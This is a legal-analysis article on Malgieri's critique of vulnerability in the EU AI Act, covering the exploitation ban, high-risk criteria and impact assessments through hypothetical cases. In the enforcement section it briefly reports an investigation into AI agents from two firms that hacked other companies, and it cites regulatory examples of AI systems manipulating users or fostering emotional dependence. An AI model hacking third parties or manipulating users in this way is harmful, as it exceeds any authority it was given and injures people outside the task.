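# Gianclaudio Malgieri on human vulnerability in the EU AI Act

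## What vulnerability means, and where the AI Act uses it

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI systems according to the harm they can do, and several of its provisions give extra protection to vulnerable people. In *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a May 2024 article for Oxford University Press's blog, legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri argues that the Act never defines vulnerability and uses the concept inconsistently. The ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities covers a short list of causes of vulnerability, while the criteria for adding new systems to the high-risk list include power imbalances in general.

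Malgieri is an associate professor of law and technology at Leiden University. He coordinates VULNERA, an international observatory on vulnerability in data protection, and wrote the book *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (2023). He developed most of his ideas about vulnerability in data protection law, and later applied them to AI.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright, including AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation (the "exploitation ban"). High-risk systems are legal but carry strict duties in areas such as risk management, data quality and documentation. A system counts as high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring or credit scoring.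 Other systems carry lighter duties or almost none. For example, a company that offers an image generator has to mark the output as artificial.

The bans have applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products. The postponed rules include the criteria for extending the high-risk list. So the narrow version of vulnerability already binds companies, but the broad one doesn't apply yet.

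Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it in its own activities. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan applicant is neither, but is usually the one whose vulnerability is at stake. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. It isn't binding by itself, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles.

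### Four ideas of vulnerability

Vulnerability is, roughly, heightened exposure to harm, whether or not that harm ever happens. Theorists disagree about who is vulnerable and why. Malgieri and Jędrzej Niklas, then at Cardiff University, surveyed the debate in *Vulnerable data subjects* (2020), and four positions in that debate matter for the AI Act.

**Universal vulnerability** is the view that every human being is vulnerable, because everyone depends on other people and on institutions. Its main source is "The Vulnerable Subject", a 2008 article by the American legal theorist Martha Fineman. For example, a fit, well-paid engineer who slips on ice and breaks a hip will depend for some months on a surgeon, a neighbour who shops for her, and sick pay, though no list of vulnerable groups would have included her the day before. Fineman criticises legal systems built around a self-sufficient,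 rational individual, and wants institutions that respond to dependence as a normal part of life. Her view stigmatises nobody, since it singles nobody out, but critics reply that it hides the violence and injustice that particular groups suffer. It is also hard to apply when drafting a law, because if everyone is vulnerable, a rule that protects "the vulnerable" gives no extra help to the people who need it most.

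**Group-based vulnerability** treats everyone in a listed group, such as children or people with disabilities, as vulnerable. Under this approach, a healthy seventy-year-old has a claim to a priority seat on a bus, but a thirty-year-old with a high fever doesn't. The approach is long established in research ethics, where documents such as the Declaration of Helsinki require special care for participants whom researchers could easily mistreat. EU law also contains many such lists. Malgieri and Niklas collected examples ranging from pregnant workers and unaccompanied minors to the cyclists and blind pedestrians in a regulation on vehicle noise. Lists are easy to apply, which is presumably why legislators like them. But the label can stigmatise the people it covers, and anyone missing from the list gets no special protection.

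On the **relational** view, a person is vulnerable towards someone, in a given context, because of an imbalance of power. A tenant in a city with no free flats may be healthy, educated and in her forties, and still be in no position to refuse what her landlord asks, but she isn't vulnerable towards her grocer. This view has no single founding author, unlike the universal view, which Fineman founded. Malgieri and Niklas found a clear legal version of it in guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the former body of EU data protection authorities. The Working Party named employees, patients, asylum seekers and others as vulnerable, then added any case of imbalance between the person and the organisation that handles the data, which made the relationship the test of vulnerability.

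**Layered vulnerability** comes from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who set it out in articles from 2009 and 2019. A person can have several sources of vulnerability at once, and these add up and change with circumstances. For a pregnant cleaner on a temporary contract whose residence permit depends on her job, the pregnancy, the contract and the permit are separate layers. They also interact, because if she loses the job, she loses the permit and probably her flat soon after. Luna calls a layer that triggers others a cascade. Giving the cleaner permanent residence would remove the permit layer but leave the others. Malgieri and Niklas report that Luna weighs each layer by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and that she derives duties from the result: to avoid making a layer worse, to remove it if possible, and otherwise to reduce it.

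These positions overlap, and the main conflict is between the group-based view and the rest. Luna accepts that everyone is vulnerable but adds that some people have more layers of vulnerability than others, which answers the complaint that the universal view treats everybody alike. Her layers are also often relationships, such as the cleaner's dependence on her employer.

### Malgieri's version, from data protection

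The 2020 paper with Niklas is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR doesn't define vulnerable people, a gap Malgieri later found in the AI Act too. It mentions them in one recital, with children as the only example. Malgieri and Niklas argued that Luna's layers could fill the gap without changing the law. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess risks to people's rights by likelihood and severity, the same two things Luna measures. An organisation that does this assessment properly would have to ask which people its data processing could hurt more than others, and why.

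Malgieri and Niklas also distinguished two kinds of vulnerability. Some people have trouble understanding what happens to their data, refusing it, or using their rights, which the paper terms decisional vulnerability. Others understand everything but still face worse consequences, for instance because a profiling system discriminates against them. Children have both problems, while an adult from an ethnic minority may have only the second, which a simpler consent form would not solve. Under the GDPR, Malgieri and Niklas think an organisation should generally not rely on consent where someone is decisionally vulnerable, and should not process the data where no safeguard can correct the imbalance between the organisation and the person.

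The 2023 book builds on this and gives more weight to power. Mona Winau (2024), in a *Book review* for the law journal SCRIPTed, reports its main hypothesis that data subjects are vulnerable when a specific power imbalance with the organisation that controls their data creates a higher risk to their fundamental rights. Scott Skinner-Thompson, who reviewed the book for the online law journal Jotwell in 2025, stresses Malgieri's debt to Fineman and his refusal to tie vulnerability to fixed demographic identities. Overall, Malgieri starts from universal vulnerability, then uses the relationship to decide who is vulnerable in a given case and layers to decide how much. He considers lists of groups too crude to settle either question on their own.

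Winau also identifies two weaknesses in the book that seem relevant to AI. It leaves unclear how much each source of vulnerability must contribute before a risk counts as high, and whether an organisation that expects some vulnerable users must apply the extra safeguards to all its users. Malgieri argues in the book that the law should contain a general definition of vulnerability and that regulators should keep accompanying guidelines up to date, but Winau notes with some regret that he didn't propose a wording. This slightly weakens Malgieri's complaint that the AI Act has no definition, since one that is both flexible and precise is evidently hard to write. Malgieri and Maria-Lucia Rebrean returned to the problem in 2025.

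Malgieri's concept is quite different from the "vulnerable consumer" of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the 2005 EU law on misleading and aggressive selling. Under that directive, a sales practice is normally judged by its effect on an average consumer, with an exception for groups who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". These are all traits of the buyer, and the list doesn't include the seller's power. Suppose a healthy forty-year-old uses a betting app, and the operator has learned from years of data what time of day she is most likely to place a bad bet. The 2005 list doesn't describe her well, because her losses aren't explained by infirmity, age or special credulity. Under Malgieri's approach she is clearly vulnerable, because the operator knows much more about her than she does about it.

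The contrast has softened somewhat over time. A 2016 report for the European Commission, which Malgieri and Niklas cite, treated consumer vulnerability as a matter of degree that also depends on a person's situation and on the market. But the text of the 2005 list did not change, and the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has a similar structure, with a short list of causes and a test of whether the practice distorts behaviour.

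### The references in the Act

In the Oxford University Press article, Malgieri counts 16 references to human vulnerability in the final Act. (EU legislators also write about the vulnerability of AI systems to attack.) None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers human vulnerability. The 2026 amendments added two more definitions, both for sizes of company. They also banned AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, and neither uses the concept of vulnerability.

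Malgieri doesn't list all 16 references, but he discusses the main ones. The table gives these under their numbers in the final Act, along with Article 9(9), which he leaves out. The last column shows which of the four ideas each provision is closest to.

| Provision | What it does | Who counts as vulnerable | Closest idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Exploitation ban | People exposed by age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Group-based, with a vague last item |
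| Article 7(2)(h) | Criterion for adding high-risk systems | People "in a vulnerable position" towards the deployer | Relational |
| Article 9(9) | Risk management by providers | Under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Group-based |
| Article 60 | Tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions | People vulnerable due to age or disability | Group-based |
| Article 79(2) | Checks by market surveillance authorities | Vulnerable groups | Group-based |
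| Article 95(2)(e) | Voluntary codes of conduct | "vulnerable persons or groups of vulnerable persons" | Group-based |
| Recital 29 | Explains the exploitation ban | For example, people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities | Group-based |
| Recital 48 | Explains high-risk systems | Children | Group-based |
| Recital 58 | Explains high-risk systems | People who depend on public benefits and services | Relational |
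| Recital 60 | Explains high-risk systems | People who depend on migration and asylum authorities | Relational |

Some of Malgieri's references don't match the final text of the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. He cites Article 90 for the codes of conduct, but they are in Article 95, and Article 90 is about alerts from a panel of scientific experts. The high-risk criterion is Article 7(2)(h), but he mostly cites it as Article 7(h), and in his conclusions as Article 7(2)(f). He also places Article 60 in the context of regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments that an authority supervises, but it covers tests outside them. These mismatches don't affect his argument, and some may be because his article appeared before the Official Journal published the Act in July 2024.

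Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. Malgieri writes that they must analyse and mitigate vulnerabilities in this assessment. The article doesn't contain the word "vulnerability", but it requires deployers to identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. His interpretation is reasonable, because it would be odd to do that without considering vulnerability.

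Of Malgieri's two criticisms, the missing definition is probably less serious than the inconsistency. The GDPR doesn't define vulnerability either, and regulators developed a workable notion through guidance. Inconsistency is harder to fix through guidance, which has to start from the wording of each provision, and the wordings differ. Among the articles in the table, only Article 7(2)(h) clearly treats vulnerability as relational, and Malgieri calls it the Act's "most exhaustive and fruitful" reference to vulnerability. The Commission has to consider it when updating the high-risk list. The articles that companies and authorities apply to systems already in use mostly refer to vulnerable groups instead.

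## The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and whom it leaves out

The exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b), has applied since 2 February 2025. It carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The most detailed interpretation of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants all the bans in Article 5 to be read narrowly. The Guidelines aren't binding, though, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

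### The four conditions

The Commission splits the ban into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour.
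4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Almost any commercial use of AI meets the condition that a system be put on the market or used. This condition covers providers as well as deployers, so a toy maker can break the law by selling a dangerous AI toy, even if no child has played with it yet.

The Commission interprets exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. Accidental harm mostly doesn't count. A banking app that blind customers can't operate is inaccessible, but it doesn't exploit their blindness. A system that disadvantages poor people because of skewed training data doesn't automatically exploit them either. This changes if the company behind it knows that it unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing about it.

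Material distortion is a substantial influence on behaviour, whether or not the company intends it. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that praises children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The manufacturer may only have wanted longer play sessions, but the toy still distorts what children do. An authority wouldn't have to show that the toy impaired a child's ability to make an informed decision, as it would under the neighbouring manipulation ban. The Commission explains that the listed groups are already less able to make such decisions and protect themselves.

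The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act doesn't define "significant", so authorities have to weigh factors such as severity, scale, reversibility and how vulnerable the affected people are. The Commission accepts that a risk tolerable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child, and recommends caution in doubtful cases. There must also be a plausible causal link from the exploitation, through the changed behaviour, to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition of the manipulation ban and concludes that both bans have a high threshold.

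The causal chain matters because many harms to vulnerable people don't result from changes in their own behaviour. Software that rejects a disabled woman's application for a flat may harm her badly without changing anything she does. The Commission isn't fully consistent about this. Its examples of significant harm include AI that charges poorer customers more for insurance, but it doesn't explain how a higher price distorts their behaviour.

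### Malgieri's objections

In the Oxford University Press article, Malgieri argues that the ban is narrower than it first seems. It covers "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or group, but only if they are due to one of the three listed sources. Someone whose vulnerability has another cause gets no protection from this ban.

Recital 29 of the AI Act takes its definition of disability from Directive (EU) 2019/882, on accessible products and services. The directive defines disability as a long-term impairment that, together with barriers in society, can keep someone from participating equally. A patient recovering from a routine operation therefore doesn't count as disabled, although for a few weeks she may depend on others more than many disabled people do.

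The phrase "specific social or economic situation", by contrast, is vague. Recital 29 gives only a few examples, such as people in extreme poverty, and Malgieri thinks the list should also include people with lower incomes, migrants, LGBTIA+ people, and political, linguistic or racial minorities. But companies need to know in advance what a ban prohibits, and he doubts that they can tell from this wording.

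Malgieri concludes that, unless courts read "social situation" very broadly, the ban leaves out employees, people who are ill but not disabled, people with addictions such as gambling or social media, and anyone who has suffered gender-based violence. Unlike Article 7, the ban doesn't mention imbalances of power, authority or knowledge.

These complaints conflict, because adding power imbalance to the ban would protect more people but make it even harder to foresee what is illegal. Malgieri seems aware of this, since he suggests that the need for foreseeability is probably why Article 5 has the shorter list. His better point is that the drafters narrowed the ban for the sake of certainty but achieved little certainty.

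The Guidelines, published nine months after Malgieri's article, give some guidance on what counts as a "specific" social or economic situation. The term means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. The situation will usually be long-term, but temporary ones such as unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status can also count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely.

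Malgieri had already criticised the ban when it was a draft. In a 2022 Leiden Law Blog post, *The draft AI Act and children*, he and Simone van der Hof, also at Leiden, objected to two of its words. The draft used "age" without mentioning children, so the word might include young adults and older people, or might not even include all children. "Harm" can mean anything in law from quantifiable damage to a mere negative effect, and they thought "adverse impact" might be a better standard. They also worried that a ban requiring likely harm could come too late, because if personalised teaching software damages a child's development, the damage may not show until nobody can undo it.

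The final text kept "age", which the Commission reads as covering everyone under 18 as well as older people. This removes most of the ambiguity, though it is still unclear whether a nineteen-year-old could ever qualify. Legislators moved away from what van der Hof and Malgieri wanted by requiring the harm to be "significant". Other changes made the ban wider. The draft covered only physical or psychological harm, and only systems whose purpose was to distort behaviour. The final version also covers financial harm and unintended effects. It adds social and economic situations too, which the Future of Privacy Forum traces to amendments by the European Parliament.

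### Four cases

The Commission's own example of an economic vulnerability is an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory loans at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. The source of the vulnerability is clearly on the list, but an authority would still have to show that the adverts are likely to make people take loans they would otherwise have refused, and that the debt would hurt them badly. The lender couldn't defend itself by saying it only looked at postcodes, because postcodes are a close proxy for poverty. But the Commission excludes targeting based on a wide range of loosely related data, such as someone's phone model, the size of their city or how much they travel. This looks like a loophole, because a good model could probably find desperate borrowers by combining many such weak signals, even if none of them is a proxy for poverty on its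 own.

Suppose a man has gambled compulsively for eight years, and a betting app has learned that he can't resist a free bet late on payday. Distortion and harm should be fairly easy to show, so the case depends on the source of his vulnerability. A compulsion isn't a legal status, and gamblers are hardly a social group in the Commission's sense. If he is deep in debt, his economic situation may count, but only if the vulnerability is due to the debt. An app that plays on his hope of winning the money back would meet that condition, but one that exploited the same compulsion while he was still solvent would not. If he were fifteen, the ban could cover him because of his age, and one of the Commission's examples is a game that hooks children with unpredictable rewards.

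Malgieri rules out treating the gambler's addiction as a disability because of the reference to the 2019 directive, but that seems too strong. The directive's definition includes long-term mental impairments and doesn't list diagnoses, and gambling disorder is a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. In Kaltoft, a 2014 employment case, the Court of Justice held that obesity isn't a disability in itself, but can be one if it limits someone's working life over the long term. By the same reasoning, an addiction that has kept a man out of work for years might qualify, while a few months of heavy betting would not. Malgieri is still probably right about most gamblers.

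Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, goes much further and reads the ban as covering vulnerabilities from prior addictions, personality traits or cognitive differences, even if they only matter at a certain time of the week. One argument is that the 2019 directive also protects people with "functional limitations", such as pregnant women and travellers with luggage. This is weak support, because Recital 29 borrows only the directive's meaning of disability, and functional limitations are a separate, wider category. The Commission's closed list also fits the wording better, since the ban lists three sources of vulnerability without "such as" or "in particular" before them.

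The third case is a woman who has left a violent partner and is sleeping on a friend's sofa. A lending app infers this from her data and offers her a ruinous loan for the deposit on a flat. Whether the ban protects her again depends on the source of her vulnerability. "Social situation" can more easily be read to include her than the gambler, particularly if she has a protection order, which is a legal status, or lives in a shelter. Her lack of money and housing may also count as an economic situation. The ban is harder to apply to a woman who still lives with her abuser, has a good salary and has told nobody, even though she may be in more danger.

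The 2026 ban on intimate images made without consent helps some victims of abuse without requiring proof of a vulnerability, a distortion of behaviour or significant harm. As Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider can break the ban without intending to produce such images, if its system foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators responded to this kind of abuse with a separate ban and apparently left the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) unchanged.

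The employee is the hardest of the four to fit under the ban. Scheduling software at a private clinic might detect that a nurse on a yearly contract never refuses extra shifts in the weeks before renewal, and offer her double shifts then until she is exhausted and gives a patient the wrong dose. The harm condition can be met, since harm to another person counts, but the source of her vulnerability is a problem. Employment is literally a legal status, but most working adults have it, and the Commission justifies this part of the ban by the lower resources and digital literacy of disadvantaged people. A court would probably want something more, such as a residence permit tied to the job. The nurse's vulnerability is relational, in that she is weak only towards her employer, and the ban has no category for that. Legislators did protect employees as such elsewhere in Article 5, by banning most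 AI that infers emotions in the workplace.

### The manipulation ban as a fallback

The Commission agrees with Malgieri that the list is closed, but adds that exploiting the vulnerabilities of other groups may fall under Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, which protects everyone. This is the best answer to his criticism, but its strength depends on what counts as manipulation.

The manipulation ban requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example through images flashed too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The "purposefully manipulative" category matters most for the excluded groups, and the Commission interprets it broadly to include tailoring highly persuasive messages to someone's personal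 data or individual weaknesses. The victim may notice the influence, as long as she can't resist it. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques in training.

This covers the gambler quite well. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which is close to what the betting app does. The ban can also help lonely people, since another example is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent on it and may drive some of them to suicidal behaviour. The gambling industry seems to be aware of the ban. In *Banned AI*, IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, warns that some practices "once considered clever engagement strategies" are now illegal.

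However, a breach of the manipulation ban is harder to prove. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The exploitation ban has no such test. The difference matters most for people who understand their situation well but have no good alternative. Suppose the lending app shows the woman on the sofa every term of the loan in plain language. She knows the price is outrageous but signs because otherwise she will have to go back to her partner. Nobody has deceived her, and it is hard to argue that her decision was uninformed. Malgieri and Niklas had already distinguished trouble with understanding or refusing from exposure to worse consequences, and the manipulation ban is much better at dealing with failures of understanding.

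The nurse is in a similar position. If the clinic hides that the software times its offers to her contract renewal, she might have a case, since the Commission says that an informed decision can require knowing how a system may affect one's behaviour. If the clinic discloses the timing, her case is much weaker, though the pressure on her is the same. The Commission also treats transparency and compliance with other laws as signs of lawful persuasion, which is sensible for ordinary advertising but doesn't help someone who can't realistically refuse.

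Other EU laws fill part of this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the GDPR's fairness principle has no comparable harm threshold. The Irish data protection authority relied on that principle when it found that TikTok had used deceptive design to nudge children towards public accounts, a decision TikTok is challenging in court. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm either, but it protects only consumers, so the woman could use it against the lender but the nurse couldn't use it against the clinic. The GDPR would apply in both cases, though its maximum fines are lower than those for breaching Article 5.

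The fallback answers Malgieri's criticism for most gamblers, and for victims of violence whom a system targets covertly, but it does little for people whom a system exploits openly, most clearly employees.

### Enforcement and private lawsuits

These readings seem untested, since no enforcement decision under Article 5(1)(b) appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Act's first enforcement test came in October and concerns a different subject, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes it as an investigation by the EU's AI Office into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other firms. In August, DLA Piper told gambling companies in *EU AI Act for the Gambling Sector* (2026) that the ban on manipulative AI was "already biting". If so, its effect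 comes more from legal advice and caution than from public penalties.

Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but victims and authorities may never see the pattern. Bello y Villarino illustrates this with betting adverts in Australia, where the AI Act doesn't apply. Personalised adverts disappear quickly and each user sees different ones, so researchers at the Australian Ad Observatory asked volunteers to donate data about the adverts Facebook showed them. They found adverts for BitStarz, an offshore casino that is illegal in Australia. They also argue that the algorithms learn to show betting adverts when people are most susceptible, for instance during big sporting events. As Bello y Villarino describes it, the research is good evidence that illegal adverts reach people unnoticed, but weaker evidence of exploitation, because finding an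 advert in someone's feed doesn't show that the system chose that person because of an addiction, or that the advert changed what they did.

Bello y Villarino doubts that regulators could make such detailed judgements about hundreds or thousands of systems, and wants private lawsuits to help them. The model is a Spanish usury law of 1908, still in force, which annuls loans at grossly disproportionate interest if the borrower accepted them out of distress, inexperience or limited mental capacity. A lender who has three or more contracts annulled must also pay a fine to the state. Similarly, courts could decide individual or collective claims about exploitative AI, and market surveillance authorities could treat repeated findings against a company as a reason to act. Recital 179 of the Act, quoted in *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), gives the general idea some support, because it explains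 that the bans apply early partly "to have an effect on other procedures, such as in civil law".

The proposal would help some of the people Malgieri worries about, because "distress" in the Spanish law describes the woman on the sofa better than anything in Article 5(1)(b). But a court that annulled her loan because of distress wouldn't have found that her vulnerability was due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and a regulator would still have to prove that before imposing a fine under the exploitation ban. Lawsuits could therefore uncover practices and settle what counts as exploitation or significant harm, but they wouldn't add anyone to the list of people the ban protects. Bello y Villarino concedes that most scholars seem to disagree, but believes courts should also accept claims based directly on the Act. Even so, Bello y Villarino doesn't propose direct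 private enforcement of the exploitation ban, because it might distort the market.

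## Vulnerable people in the rules on high-risk systems

An AI system is classed as high-risk because of its intended use, so having vulnerable users isn't enough. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A companion chatbot for lonely pensioners falls under none of these, and its provider has none of the high-risk duties, however dependent the pensioners become. Vulnerability isn't a criterion in the other route to high-risk status either, which covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when EU law requires a third party to check the product before sale.

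Vulnerability matters when the Commission changes the list of high-risk uses. Article 7 lets it add, modify or remove uses by delegated act, which is quicker than ordinary legislation. To add a use, the Commission must find that it belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out eleven criteria for judging the risk, including vulnerability (criterion (h)), how autonomously the system acts, what harm it has already caused and how reversible the outcome is. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, reads this set as exhaustive and quotes a recital saying that the original list rests on the same criteria.

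The restriction to eight areas limits how much Article 7 can help people whom the exploitation ban leaves out. Betting isn't one of the areas, so the Commission couldn't add the gambler's app to Annex III even if it considered him extremely vulnerable. The nurse is better protected, because the annex already lists systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour.

### The criterion, phrase by phrase

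Criterion (h) begins with "the extent to which", so vulnerability is a matter of degree. The people affected must be "in a vulnerable position", which Malgieri reads as a condition someone is in, not a label that defines them. An asylum seeker waiting for a decision is in such a position, and may leave it when he gets a residence permit.

The criterion is relational because a person must be in a vulnerable position "in relation to the deployer", but it leaves out relationships with any other party. If a school uses teaching software that collects a lot of data, the criterion covers a pupil's vulnerability in relation to the school but not the software firm.

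In the Oxford University Press article, Malgieri infers that vulnerability is based on an "imbalance of power". This reading fits the draft better than the final Act. The draft, as van der Hof and Malgieri quoted it on the Leiden Law Blog, described people as vulnerable "in particular due to an imbalance of power". The final text presents an imbalance of power "or" a vulnerable position as alternatives. The change makes little practical difference, since the Commission has to weigh both, but the Act no longer states outright that an imbalance of power makes people vulnerable. Malgieri can still point to the words "in relation to" and to the listed sources of vulnerability, several of which concern power.

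Those sources are status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, and age. Malgieri traces knowledge, age and status to the weaker person, authority to the stronger party, and economic or social circumstances to society. The words "in particular" before the list mean that the Commission can consider other sources too.

Two recitals tie vulnerability to dependence. Recital 58 describes people who apply for or receive essential public benefits as typically dependent on them, and Recital 60 describes migrants as dependent on the authorities' decisions. Malgieri notes that this link fits earlier legal writing on vulnerability, such as Fineman's. He doesn't discuss criterion (g), which separately covers dependence and whether people can reasonably opt out of the system's outcome. Criteria (g) and (h) together are closer to his own concept of vulnerability than (h) alone.

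### A benefit claimant

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has lost her warehouse job and lives on housing benefit. Her municipality uses an AI system that scores claimants for fraud risk and picks some for home visits. Annex III already lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Whether choosing whom to visit counts as evaluating eligibility is debatable. If it doesn't, the Commission could consider adding this use to Annex III, since essential benefits are one of the annex's eight areas.

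The imbalance of power is large because the municipality can stop her rent money and she has no comparable power over it. It also has the authority to demand her bank statements. She doesn't know that the score exists or what raised it. Her economic circumstances are bad enough that one missed payment would put her in arrears, and her age makes it harder to find another job. Under criterion (g), she can't opt out, because nobody else pays housing benefit.

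If the same municipality scored homeowners who apply for a solar panel grant, it would have much the same authority and advantage in knowledge over them. But an applicant who did not get the grant would still have a home, and so would be far less vulnerable. A test based only on age would wrongly treat a retired homeowner as more vulnerable than the claimant.

The criterion alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the Commission would also have to weigh the benefits of catching fraud, whether an official can override the score, and whether existing law already offers effective redress. The woman also couldn't rely on Article 7 herself, because it binds the Commission and so a municipality can't breach it.

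### Articles 5 and 7 compared

| Source of vulnerability | Exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b) | High-risk criterion, Article 7(2)(h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Named | Named |
| Disability | Named | Not named, but the list is open |
| Social or economic position | Only a "specific" situation | Any "economic or social circumstances" |
| Status, authority, knowledge | Not named | Named |
| Imbalance of power | Not named | Named, as an alternative to a vulnerable position |
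| Other sources | Excluded | Possible |

Malgieri is right that Article 7 describes vulnerability much more broadly than the ban in Article 5, although it is odd that Article 7 doesn't mention disability. He tentatively suggests that the two may differ in breadth because a ban has to be foreseeable, while Article 7 only gives instructions to a regulator.

This explains well why the list in Article 7 is open. The words "in particular" would make it harder to predict what the ban covers, but they cause few problems in Article 7 because the Commission has to interpret them first. Companies then deal with a concrete entry in Annex III, such as the one on filtering job applications.

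The need for foreseeability justifies a closed list in Article 5, but it doesn't explain why the list leaves out imbalances of power. A closed list can name relationships, such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, and most companies would recognise these more easily than a "specific social or economic situation". The ban on emotion recognition already works this way, since it applies in workplaces and schools.

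Cabral would have preferred a general test to lists of high-risk systems, arguing that lists are too inflexible to protect people's rights and that they give businesses less certainty than they seem to. A general test might cover the pensioners' chatbot. But if it included criterion (h), companies would have to judge imbalances of power themselves, and the high-risk rules would then have the foreseeability problem that Malgieri sees in the ban.

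### Risk management and children

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 9(9), it must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect under-18s and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, a software firm can test whether its fraud score gives wrong results for people with irregular incomes, but it can't change a municipality's power over them.

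Testing for bias can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow deployers as well as providers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The municipality could therefore use data on ethnicity to check whether its score singles out claimants from an ethnic minority, but the new rule doesn't require it to.

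In their 2022 blog post, van der Hof and Malgieri responded to a proposal by the European Parliament's lead negotiators to add AI to the high-risk list if children were meant to use it in ways that significantly affect their development. They objected that someone would apparently have to prove the impact first. They also pointed out that personalised teaching software can help children, depending on its design, the school and the child. They suggested that its providers carry out a child impact assessment, based on children's rights, that puts the child's welfare first and looks at more than harm. They also wanted the software's impacts monitored repeatedly in the settings where children use it.

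The final Act contains no such assessment, and Annex III has no entry for AI aimed at children. It does list systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools, including when the results are used to steer how pupils learn. Personalised teaching software will therefore often be high-risk in schools, though an app that parents buy for home use probably won't be. Even in schools, Article 9(9) covers only adverse impacts, so a provider that has ruled out harm doesn't have to consider whether its software is good for children.

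### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Deployers are better placed than providers to assess relational vulnerability, because they are the other party to the relationship. But Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) point out in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that private employers that provide no public services are exempt. The nurse's clinic may have to do an assessment if it provides public healthcare, but a warehouse with the same scheduling software would not.

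Malgieri's claim that deployers must analyse and mitigate vulnerabilities in this assessment goes further than the text of Article 27. Deployers have to describe six things:

- how they will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which categories of people and groups it is likely to affect in the specific context
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

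The duty to identify affected groups and their risks supports the "analyse" part of Malgieri's claim. "Mitigate" is harder to defend, because the last item covers what happens after something has gone wrong. The legislative history doesn't support this part either, since the Parliament's 2023 version explicitly required deployers to assess risks to marginalised people and vulnerable groups, and the final text dropped this requirement.

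National law could close the gap for public deployers. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that Article 27 is only a minimum standard and that national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny. If so, they could require a municipality to analyse its claimants' vulnerability explicitly.

### How severe is an impact?

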